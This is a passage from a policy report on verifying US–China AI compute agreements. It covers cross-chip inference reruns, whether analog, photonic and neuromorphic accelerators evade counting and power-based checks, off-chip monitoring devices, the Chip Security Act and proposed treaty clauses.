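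| Zero-knowledge proofs (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | Nvidia A100 and CPUs | 13 billion |

Cooper and colleagues expect their approach to work on any chip that follows the arithmetic standard correctly, but say that testing it on chips from different makers is an open problem. The models tested are also far smaller than China Telecom's, which has 285 billion weights. A larger model runs across many chips, which adds places where the order of additions can change.

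The most useful next experiment is to run the same open model on one Ascend server and one Nvidia server, with the same prompts and seeds, and measure the gap between their results with DiFR. This would be fairly cheap. The DiFR code is public and works with vLLM, a widely used inference program that also runs on Huawei's chips through a separate version. If the gap is close to the one between an A100 and an H200, an American Verifier could check much of China's declared inference on its own Nvidia machines. If the gap is as large as the one between the two inference programs, the Verifier would need Ascends in the trusted cluster, or an agreement that declared models run in integer arithmetic.

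## Analog, photonic and other unconventional hardware

Factory counts, signed records, power meters and reruns were designed for digital chips, which store numbers as zeros and ones and can repeat a calculation exactly if engineers take enough care. Some companies and universities are building accelerators that multiply with electric currents or light. Ansari's survey of twenty hardware mechanisms does not cover optical or neuromorphic chips systematically. If such chips worked well enough, a state could build up computing power that an agreement's definitions would not cover and its inspectors would not detect.

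### How the main families compute

An analog computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage. Its parts all work at the same time and don't fetch instructions from memory, which can make it fast and energy-efficient (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, 2026).

An analog in-memory chip uses this approach for an AI model's multiplications. It has a grid of wires with a programmable resistor at each crossing. The resistor's conductance, G, measures how easily current flows through it and stores one of the model's weights. Each input arrives as a voltage, V, on one row of the grid. The current through each resistor is G × V, and the currents that reach the same column add up:

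I = Σ G × V

Suppose a column has conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens and receives inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The currents are 0.6 and 0.5 microamps, which add up to 1.1 microamps in the column. The circuit has multiplied two pairs of numbers and added the products in one step, and a grid with a million crossings could do a million multiplications in the same time. *Mixed-Precision In-Memory Computing* (2017) describes a prototype of that size. Its hardware could read only one crossing at a time, so the researchers added the products outside the chip. Most of the error came from random fluctuations in the current.

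The rest of such a system is digital. Converters turn the inputs into voltages and the output currents back into bits, and ordinary circuits handle memory and control. In *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025), a resistive array does the matrix multiplication and a commercial Xilinx processor does everything else.

Photonic chips multiply by changing the strength of light. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua et al., 2026), written by employees of the photonic chip company Lightelligence, compares the main designs. An interferometer splits a beam, delays one half and recombines the two halves so that the waves partly cancel. It is easy to reprogram but takes up a lot of space. Microscopic rings that trap light are much smaller but sensitive to temperature. Other designs store weights in a material that holds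 its state without power, but the material switches slowly and wears out.

A neural network also needs a nonlinear step between multiplications, which is hard to do with light. As of September 2026, photonic circuits had yet to do both kinds of operation entirely in light at very high speed, according to *High-speed reservoir computing using photonic integrated circuit optical parametric oscillators* (Parto, Li et al., 2026). Commercial designs therefore pair photonic arrays with electronics. The American company Lightmatter's processor has 50 billion transistors, according to the company's *A New Kind of Computer*. That is more than half as many as an H100 has.

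Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and computation in the same place. Many send brief electrical spikes only when an input triggers one, and some keep adjusting their weights while they run. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) discusses what these features mean for regulation.

A chip with one model's weights fixed in its wiring is still fully digital. It needs no separate memory for the weights, but it can't train that model or run a different one.

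### What the demonstrations measured

Lightmatter and Lightelligence published the strongest photonic results in *Nature* in April 2025. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* describes Lightelligence as a Boston company, but its staff list a Chinese affiliation, Xizhi Technology, in the 2026 review they wrote. Microsoft researchers Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) published *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* in September 2025. *LightIN*, a more recent paper, describes a small programmable photonic chip.

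| System | What it ran | Size | Precision | Speed and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Image recognition, language understanding, Atari games | Four arrays of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | Measured: 65.5 trillion operations a second at 79.6 watts |
| Lightelligence's PACE | Optimisation problems | One array of 64 × 64 | 7.61 bits | Measured: 3 nanoseconds per cycle |
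| LightIN | Image recognition | 4 × 4 matrices | 6.22 bits | Measured: 1.875 picojoules per multiplication |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Small images, curve fitting, optimisation | 256 weights, or 4,096 in 16 passes | 9 bits | Projected: 500 trillion operations per joule |

Lightmatter's measured efficiency is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, between the 0.54 trillion estimated for Huawei's CloudMatrix and the 1.24 trillion for Nvidia's NVL72. Those two figures cover whole machines, while Lightmatter's covers only the processor. Lightmatter may count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, since its four arrays contain 65,536 multipliers. Counting them separately, as US export rules do, would double its figure. Either way, the most capable photonic processor has shown no large energy advantage over digital chips.

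Lightmatter labels its processor "16-bit", but the analog part computes with fewer bits. The processor scales each block of numbers by a common factor before the analog computation, then scales the result back digitally. Liu and colleagues report that it kept 97.8 per cent of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on one image test, without retraining the model. They also say that PACE solved its optimisation problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs, but they were assessing their own company's chip.

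Microsoft's machine sends light from 16 tiny LEDs through a panel of adjustable pixels that holds the weights. Detectors add up the light, analog electronics apply the nonlinear step, and the signal repeats this loop until it settles. Settling can take 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled the output for 6.4 microseconds, about 35 times as long, to reduce noise. In the 256-weight version, a digital layer with 12,544 weights prepared each image and another with 160 produced the answer, so the optical computer held only about 2 per cent of the network's weights.

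Kalinin and colleagues base their efficiency projection on a machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights, running at 2 billion cycles a second on 800 watts. The machine would hold nearly 400,000 times as many weights as the optical hardware they built. They compare its projected efficiency with 4.5 trillion operations per joule for the latest GPUs at the same precision.

LightIN's 1.875 picojoules per multiplication is about four times the energy implied by that GPU figure, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Resistive arrays have reached a larger scale. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* mentions a 64-core in-memory chip from IBM that can run deep neural networks. Zhong Sun of Peking University has instead worked on solving systems of equations. *Hybrid Analog-Digital Approximate Inverse Preconditioning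 for Krylov Methods* (2026) cites his 2019 design for solving them in one step with a resistive array, and a 2025 paper in *Nature Electronics* on more precise and scalable chips.

None of these systems has trained a large language model or served one to customers. Lightmatter's chip ran BERT, a language model from 2018, and produced text in the style of Shakespeare, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Microsoft's researchers trained their models on a digital simulation of the machine and then loaded the weights onto the hardware.

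The largest language model in these demonstrations ran on NorthPole, an IBM chip that Kashif and colleagues classify as neuromorphic. Sixteen NorthPole cards in one server ran a model with 3 billion weights, more efficiently and with less delay than several GPUs. But NorthPole stores its weights in ordinary digital memory and multiplies 4-bit integers, so it is much more like a GPU than a brain. The GPUs in the comparison used 16-bit numbers for the model's intermediate values, which probably explains part of NorthPole's advantage. Storing 4-bit weights for a model the size of China Telecom's would take about 740 NorthPole cards.

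Language models are also a poor fit for analog arrays because of attention, the step that relates each word to the words before it. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that both change with the text, so neither can be stored in the array beforehand. Training is even harder to do on these arrays because it changes every weight at every step.

### Counting and classifying the chips

Ansari put the number of facilities worldwide that can make chips below 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023. Lightmatter would need one of these to make its control chips, which use a 12-nanometre process. Far more factories can make PACE's control chip, which uses a 28-nanometre process, or the 2017 resistive prototype, which used a 90-nanometre one. MIRI's draft treaty exempts chips made on processes older than 28 nanometres, so it would just cover PACE, but would exempt it if its control chip were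 made on a 40-nanometre process.

Microsoft's machine would be harder to count. It uses consumer-grade parts, and Kalinin and colleagues say that manufacturers already make all the main types of these parts on whole wafers. An inspector would have to track LEDs, light sensors and display panels, most of which go into other products. Tracking memory deliveries wouldn't help either, because the machine keeps its weights in the display panel. NorthPole similarly keeps its weights on the chip.

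Photonic factories are also harder to monitor because they can make optical links between digital chips as well as processors. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says that the company arranged a path to mass production with GlobalFoundries and Amkor in 2024, and the production hardware it showed in 2025 was for links. An inspector counting photonic wafers would have to check each chip's layout to tell links from processors.

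Today's photonic chips would still be a poor way to hide computing power. Matching 5,000 B300s, or about 19,000 H100s, would take roughly 290,000 of Lightmatter's processors. Each photonic die measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres, according to Physics World, so about 167 fit on a wafer. The processors would need 6,900 wafers, assuming no defects, and would draw 23 megawatts, compared with 13 for the H100s. Counting a multiplication and an addition as separate operations would halve all three photonic figures. An older factory could make that many wafers in a few weeks, but the power demand would be hard to hide.

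Performance thresholds are based on counting digital operations and multiplying by their bit length. Lightmatter's processor has a TPP of about 1,050 or 2,100, depending on what counts as an operation, far below the American threshold of 4,800 in either case. Bit length is harder to define for an analog chip. PACE's figure of 7.61 bits is a measure of its precision in the presence of noise, which could change with temperature or calibration.

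Some analog circuits don't compute through a sequence of operations. Solving 1,000 equations takes a digital processor about 670 million operations, while a resistive circuit reaches the answer in one step. Ulmann and colleagues point out that running time is also a poor measure of computation, because an analog machine can run the same calculation faster or slower. For one broad class of analog machines, they describe a better measure, the length of the path that the solution traces as it develops. To use it, inspectors would have to record the machine's internal signals.

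Speed could be a misleading measure of Microsoft's projected machine. At 400 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, it would count as about 200 H100s, twelve times the MIRI draft's limit for a single site. Yet its panels would hold only 100 million weights, or about 0.1 gigabytes, compared with an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. It could reach that speed only by applying the same small set of weights repeatedly.

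Kashif and colleagues argue that computing thresholds don't apply to neuromorphic chips, because a spiking chip does work only when something happens in its input and uses few conventional operations. The argument is convincing for spiking chips but not for NorthPole, because an inspector could count its 4-bit multiplications like a GPU's. A chip with fixed weights may have no general multipliers to count.

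MIRI defines AI chips by purpose, so its definition doesn't rely on arithmetic and would cover an analog accelerator whatever its physics. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an agreement with a computing threshold must also specify which types of chip to track, and a list of GPUs and TPUs would leave out unconventional chips. A chip's purpose can still be disputed when the hardware has several uses. LightIN can compute, switch network traffic and encrypt data on one chip, and Microsoft's machine also solves settlement problems for banks.

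### Checking the work

A signed record from an analog chip would come from its digital control part. It could cover that part's software and the weights it loaded, but not what the array did with them. In a system like the one with the Xilinx processor, an operator could also attach a different array. LightIN may help detect such a swap because it can act as a physical unclonable function, meaning that tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond to light in its own way. Inspectors could record a chip's responses and check them later. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could sit on the digital side, though it would have to infer the calculation from the data entering and leaving the array.

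Network taps should carry over to this hardware more easily. Analog arrays are small, so a large model would need many of them, and they would have to exchange intermediate results. If those results travel as bits, a tap can hash them. If chips passed analog light signals directly to each other, two readings of the same signal would differ slightly, so their hashes would not match.

Power meters would work as a way to estimate computation on existing unconventional hardware, because its measured efficiency is close to that of digital chips. They would fail if Microsoft's efficiency projection came true. A single 800-watt machine could then reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. It would use about 560 kilowatt-hours, too little for an inspector to notice in a building's electricity bill. This example only illustrates scale, because the machine isn't designed for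 training. But a Verifier that assumed the efficiency of the best known digital accelerator would underestimate the machine's computation by a factor of 100.

Power use may also reveal less about the computation on photonic hardware. Lightmatter has to stabilise about a million optical elements against changes in temperature and other conditions, and the power for this may vary little with the computation. Spiking chips, by contrast, use energy in proportion to the number of spikes, so a meter could be used to estimate how busy such a chip was, but not the equivalent number of conventional operations.

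Verifiers can only compare a rerun of declared work with the original statistically, because electrical noise differs on every run, even on the same chip. Microsoft's researchers repeated some curve-fitting runs up to 11 times and averaged the results to get a smooth curve.

A trusted digital computer can still check analog work in principle. Ulmann and colleagues explain that an analog machine that has to tolerate noise can't compute anything that a digital one can't. Microsoft's digital simulation chose the same label as the hardware for 99.8 per cent of test images. Honest GPU runs matched each other about as often in the DiFR tests, but Microsoft's task was easier because it had ten possible labels instead of a whole vocabulary of tokens. An analog language model would probably match its simulation less often.

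Because these chips are noisy, a verifier must accept larger differences between outputs than on a digital chip, which gives a cheating Prover more room. Training on the device makes verification harder. *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* describes the limits of simulating optical hardware and trains the processor directly instead. Weights trained this way could compensate for the flaws of one particular device, so neither a simulation nor a second device would reproduce its outputs. Neuromorphic chips that keep learning are even harder to verify because they have no fixed set of weights for the Prover to commit to.

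The table's verdict on thresholds for spiking chips comes from published work by Kashif and colleagues. The other verdicts are this report's own assessments.

| Mechanism | Analog in-memory | Photonic | Neuromorphic | Fixed-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting at the factory | Weak, since older factories can make the chips | Weak, since the same factories make optical links | Depends on the process, with no HBM to count | Good if a large model needs advanced dies |
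| Performance thresholds | Unclear bit length and operation count | Unclear bit length | Fail for spiking chips, work for NorthPole | Unclear without general multipliers |
| Signed records | Cover the control part, not the array | Cover the control part, not the array | Harder if weights keep changing | Same as other digital chips |
| Network taps | Work on digital links | Fail on analog light signals | Work on digital links | Work |
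| Power estimates | Work only if efficiency is known | Work today, fail at projected efficiency | Track spikes, not operations | Need separate calibration |
| Re-execution | Approximate | Approximate | Exact for frozen digital models only | Exact in principle |

### How soon this matters

One view is that verification can concentrate on digital chips for now. Frontier training systems use digital accelerators with HBM, and analog demonstrations are many orders of magnitude smaller. Lightmatter writes that today's problem is connecting millions of chips, and presents its own photonic processor as a look ahead. China has had a strong reason to find alternatives since American export controls began in 2022, yet the published analog results remain small.

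The opposing view is that a rule limited to today's chips would encourage states to develop others. Switching to analog hardware would take much longer than Nvidia's redesigns for the Chinese market did, but a treaty might last for decades. Verification also takes years to prepare, with Ansari citing estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop security functions on a chip and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Such rules are enforceable because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari expects it to become less so between about 2032 and 2036.

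Harack and colleagues expect hardware rules to stay relevant however AI methods develop, because all AI needs hardware to run on. That reasoning supports rules about computing in general, but not an agreement that names only GPUs and TPUs.

The measurements so far favour the first view. It would gain support if the next analog systems still ran models with millions of weights instead of billions, or if their energy advantage disappeared once researchers counted the energy used by converters, lasers and memory. If countries under export controls kept spending on HBM, that would also suggest they had found no substitute for it.

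The second view would gain support if an independent laboratory measured an analog machine running a model with billions of weights using a tenth of the energy of a GPU server. Training a language model on such hardware would be stronger evidence, since every demonstration here with a reported training method trained its models digitally or on a small optical device. Large government orders for photonic or resistive chips made in older factories would also be a warning sign, as would a sudden stop in publications from the leading groups.

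## Extending verification to hardware it was not designed for

Evidence from people can be used for new hardware with no technical work. An engineer who helps to hide a training run can report it whether the run uses Huawei's chips, Google's chips or a photonic machine that no treaty mentions. Verification devices around the chip need some adaptation, while new functions inside the chip require its designer's help and take years to add.

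### Asking the people involved

Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on staff and spies. In a whistleblower programme, employees could report violations of the agreement in confidence. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but say that success depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If only 20 know, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The real chances would probably be lower, because a state would choose loyal people and could punish anyone who talked.

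Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. This could help especially with Chinese chips, because SMIC's engineers know its yields and outsiders have to guess them. Interviews fail if staff involved in a violation lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent and can look for undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues note that, besides being of uncertain effectiveness, spying is more adversarial and third parties can't easily check what it finds. If Washington accused Beijing based on an intercepted message, it would have to expose its source or ask other governments to take its word. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking could give a state a reliable, continuous view of everything a rival computes, though both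 can help it check the rival's declarations.

Harack and colleagues would not rely on personnel checks alone to verify an agreement, because people can be unreliable and access to them creates security problems. But governments could set up these checks fairly quickly and run them while engineers build the hardware.

### Adding devices to existing machines

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and deploy off-chip devices in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. That estimate covers only the devices. A working verification system also needs a trusted data centre, inspections of existing machines and tested software for analysing the records. In the same study, they judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states could after five years of serious effort.

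Some devices would be ready sooner than others. Inspectors would mainly have to seal power meters and calibrate them for each chip, and the parts for a tap at the edge of a data centre are already on the market. Cankaya estimates that taps on copper links would take at least a year to reach manufacturing. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest taps would also require companies to redesign the hardware next to the chip.

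These devices need an enclosure around the machines, or the operator could bypass the devices with an extra cable. Inspectors would check the hardware inside and then monitor it continuously. The enclosure could be a server case, a rack or a locked room, none of which requires changing the chip. Armed forces might still refuse to tell foreigners where their computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the owner moved them to a secret location.

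They also propose running two systems in parallel, one using the chip's confidential computing to commit to its work and the other using devices on the network. This is most useful where the Verifier distrusts the chipmaker. Huawei's signature on an Ascend's records proves little to an American inspector, but to go undetected, a false record would have to match traffic recorded by non-Huawei hardware.

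### Building the devices together

The two sides would have to trust the taps and meters, and neither would accept a device that the other had made in private. Harack and colleagues offer two solutions: testing finished devices without damaging them, or manufacturing them together on older, trailing-node production lines. Joint manufacture could work like this:

1. Both sides agree on an open design that does one job, such as hashing network traffic.
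2. Their inspectors compare the factory's masks with the design and watch production.
3. Each side picks finished devices at random and takes them apart.
4. Both sides contribute to the secret keys, then seal the remaining devices and install them.

If one device in 100 were altered, dismantling 300 would expose the change about 95 per cent of the time. This would cost $1.5 million at $5,000 per device, Cankaya's price for a mid-range programmable chip.

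Trailing-node lines suit this work because a tap or a sensor doesn't need the fastest transistors. Many factories run such processes, so the two states could choose one in a third country. That factory would also have fewer commercial secrets to protect than TSMC's or SMIC's most advanced lines.

An accelerator made on an older-node line would be too slow to compete. Leading-node lines are too secret for foreign inspectors to monitor easily, and fully checking a finished chip destroys it. Harack and colleagues therefore call both verifying and jointly producing leading-node chips open problems.

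Joint manufacture is therefore better suited to devices that sample the traffic or monitor slower links, even though they capture less than a processor fast enough to inspect everything.

### How long each repair would take

| Repair | Time needed | Works on chips already installed | Needs the chipmaker's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation | Yes | No |
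| Meters, and taps on fibre | Perhaps several months for the devices, up to five years for a full system | Yes | Mostly for calibration and data formats |
| Taps on copper links | At least a year before manufacturing starts | Yes, with changes to servers | For some designs |
| New functions in the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | No | Yes |

The last row comes from Ansari, who credits the estimate to Aarne and colleagues. The estimate assumes that leading chip companies do the work. Huawei's release schedule adds some delay, because a new function has to wait for a new chip.

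If Huawei started in January 2027 and finished in 18 months, the design would be ready in mid-2028. The Ascend 970 is due late that year, but a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, so production would already have begun. The function would first appear in the 980, in 2029. If development took four years, the function would also miss the 990, due in 2030, and first appear in a successor that Huawei has not announced. If the new chips then took four years to spread, they would be in wide use between 2033 and about 2035.

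Yearly releases also help, because new chips soon provide more computing power than old ones. Suppose that the function arrives in 2029 and that Huawei produces 230,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates. If output doubled every year, chips made before 2029 would provide about 6 per cent of the computing power Huawei produced from 2026 through 2032. If output stayed flat, they would provide 43 per cent.

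Even the 6 per cent gap would amount to 1.6 million B300-equivalents, more than 300 times a limit of 5,000. Inspectors would still need external devices on the older chips, or proof that their owners had destroyed the chips.

### Whether the window is closing

Ansari argues that on-chip mechanisms must be introduced while only a few companies in a few countries make advanced chips, because governments can then require all of those companies to include them. By Ansari's estimates, that leverage will shrink at about the time the mechanisms would become widespread.

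Much of the opportunity to influence Huawei's chips has already passed, because an American order to TSMC no longer affects them. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose from 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers in a year. These figures cover all of SMIC's processes, so they don't measure AI chip production. A telecoms analyst in the article names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. Foreign governments still have some influence over those machines.

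But the leverage matters less for an agreement with China than Ansari's argument assumes. Washington can require Nvidia to add a function to chips it sells abroad, but it can't require Huawei to do so. An agreement that lets inspectors into Chinese data centres would need Beijing's consent anyway, and if Beijing consented, it could order Huawei to add the function and SMIC to admit inspectors. Chinese production can stay concentrated in a few companies while world production spreads out.

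*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes *verification-based* agreements of this kind. Ideally, every state able to make AI chips would join and add monitoring hardware to a significant share of its own data-centre chips. The hardware would not block forbidden work. Each state would comply because the others would probably stop complying if it didn't.

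The reply to Ansari is convincing for a treaty between the United States and China, but weaker for the rest of the world. Those two governments could now bind most of the companies that design advanced accelerators, but if five more countries learned to make them, the treaty might need seven governments to agree. Scher and Thiergart suggest that members could share a list of countries to which nobody exports AI chips or their main components without an international licence. They doubt that the scheme would survive if a member later decided to break it, and it would do nothing about a country that made its own chips. The narrowing window is therefore a better reason to start negotiating early than to think that pressure can replace negotiation.

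American policy also reduces the number of Chinese data centres where Nvidia could help inspectors. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. A telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times said a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

### What each side would gain and risk

China has a lot to gain from mutual inspections, because American companies own far more computing power. Beijing could check whether Google or OpenAI was keeping to a limit, which it has few ways of doing now. Letting inspectors test Ascend chips would also help Chinese operators, because inspectors would otherwise assume the chips are as efficient as the best known design. Baker and colleagues add that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries. American firms would then sell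 more chips, and Chinese firms could buy better ones.

Washington would learn how many accelerators China makes and what they do. Beijing's main risk is still that this knowledge would help American officials tighten export controls. Both sides would have to worry about security flaws, because an inspector who finds a weakness in a chip's firmware may have found a way into every data centre that uses the chip.

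Inspection would reveal more about some chips than others. Nvidia has sold GPUs in China for years, so Chinese laboratories have had plenty to take apart, and a formal inspection of an H100 would reveal less than a first inspection of a chip that stays inside its maker's data centres. Beijing would therefore see an exchange of Ascends for H100s as unequal. Exchanging Ascends for TPUs would be fairer, but Google would then bear much of the burden of a deal between governments.

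### What Chinese officials and researchers have said

China's public statements support international rules for AI but don't specify how compliance would be checked. When the heads of American AI laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). A day later he called for a framework based on broad consensus, with the United Nations as the main channel. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities had just released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended technical measures.

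Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, went a little further in October. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards". None of these reported remarks mentions inspections, chips or proof of compliance, but Beijing's preference for the United Nations suggests that it might accept an international inspectorate more readily than an American one.

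Some Chinese academics have been more direct. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice as evidence that researchers see a particular need for verification. Its signatories include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, alongside Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Chinese signatories could help design a scheme that their government would consider, though they don't speak for it.

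Chinese companies hold the information that inspectors would need. Huawei has promised to publish the specification of its UnifiedBus interconnect, which would help, but the promise did not include inspections. According to Global Times, Cambricon says its chips and underlying software use its own instruction set, so inspectors would depend on the company to document it.

### The Chip Security Act and trust

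The United States may soon require some verification of its own chip exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have gone to countries such as China. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass this year's bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

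The Act would allow several methods, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chip. To locate a chip from its signals, a trusted server sends it a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign the number and send it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 30 milliseconds. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Beijing.

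An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer. The method assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key into another device. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Industry has disagreed about whether companies can track chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the legislation, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States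 must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

The Act could harm the prospects of a treaty even if the technology works. It would check American chips abroad but not Ascends or domestic TPUs, so it would give experience with location checks but no reciprocity. Its supporters present it as part of an effort to hold China back. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", alongside calls to send China neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Beijing could reasonably conclude that chip verification is a form of export control.

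A treaty could use the same method on more equal terms. Both sides could run the servers, apply the test to Ascends, TPUs and Nvidia chips alike, and learn only whether each chip was at its declared site. The treaty's designers would also have to keep locating a chip separate from disabling it. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them.

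The inspection option also needs work. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version of the Act that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic" on-site audits as one permitted method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a company with advance notice could move evidence before the auditors arrived. To prevent this, a treaty would need random or short-notice visits.

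### Treaty clauses for new hardware

A treaty that names today's products would be out of date within a year, given how often Huawei and Nvidia release new ones. The following clauses would let it adapt:

1. **Declaration.** A state declares each new type of accelerator when the factory starts the first wafers. With Ascends, this would give inspectors about eight months to prepare. The declaration would list the factory, the die area, the speed in each number format, the memory and the interconnect.
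2. **Samples.** Inspectors choose chips at random from the production line, and later from data centres. They measure the energy each operation uses and record how the chip rounds numbers, so that meters and reruns work from the first day.
3. **A default.** Scher and colleagues would require states to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't verify well enough, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off.
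4. **Refusal.** Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can, or making it a violation in its own right.
5. **Review.** Every year, a joint technical body updates the conversion rates between chips and the list of covered products. It also reviews any unconventional machine that can run a model with billions of weights, whatever its physics.

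The third clause is the harshest, because it could leave a cluster like DeepSeek's idle if testing ran late. Like the rule for classifying new chips, it would need a deadline so that inspectors couldn't stall. A milder rule would let new chips run inside monitored enclosures during testing, while the Verifier assumes they are as efficient as the best known accelerator. The stricter rule might suit hardware that doesn't compute digitally, which could be more efficient than the Verifier assumes.

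Harack and colleagues recommend gradual implementation, which would help here. States could try the clauses on one new chip from each side before applying them to every product.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments are not publicly discussing clauses like these. In September 2026 they announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China said it was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

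On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in charge, and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes these aims, which do not include chips or verification.

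Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Checking that promise would be very hard. Harack and colleagues rank AI-enabled weapons among the least verifiable subjects for an agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen.

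Chips came up mainly as a source of conflict. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned AI chips. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

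The exchange on testing models is the part of the agenda closest to verification. It could include a joint comparison of the same open model's answers on Ascend and Nvidia machines, which would reveal no secrets and require no inspection. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be a candidate because its weights are public and, according to Global Times, an open-source project lists support for it on Huawei hardware.
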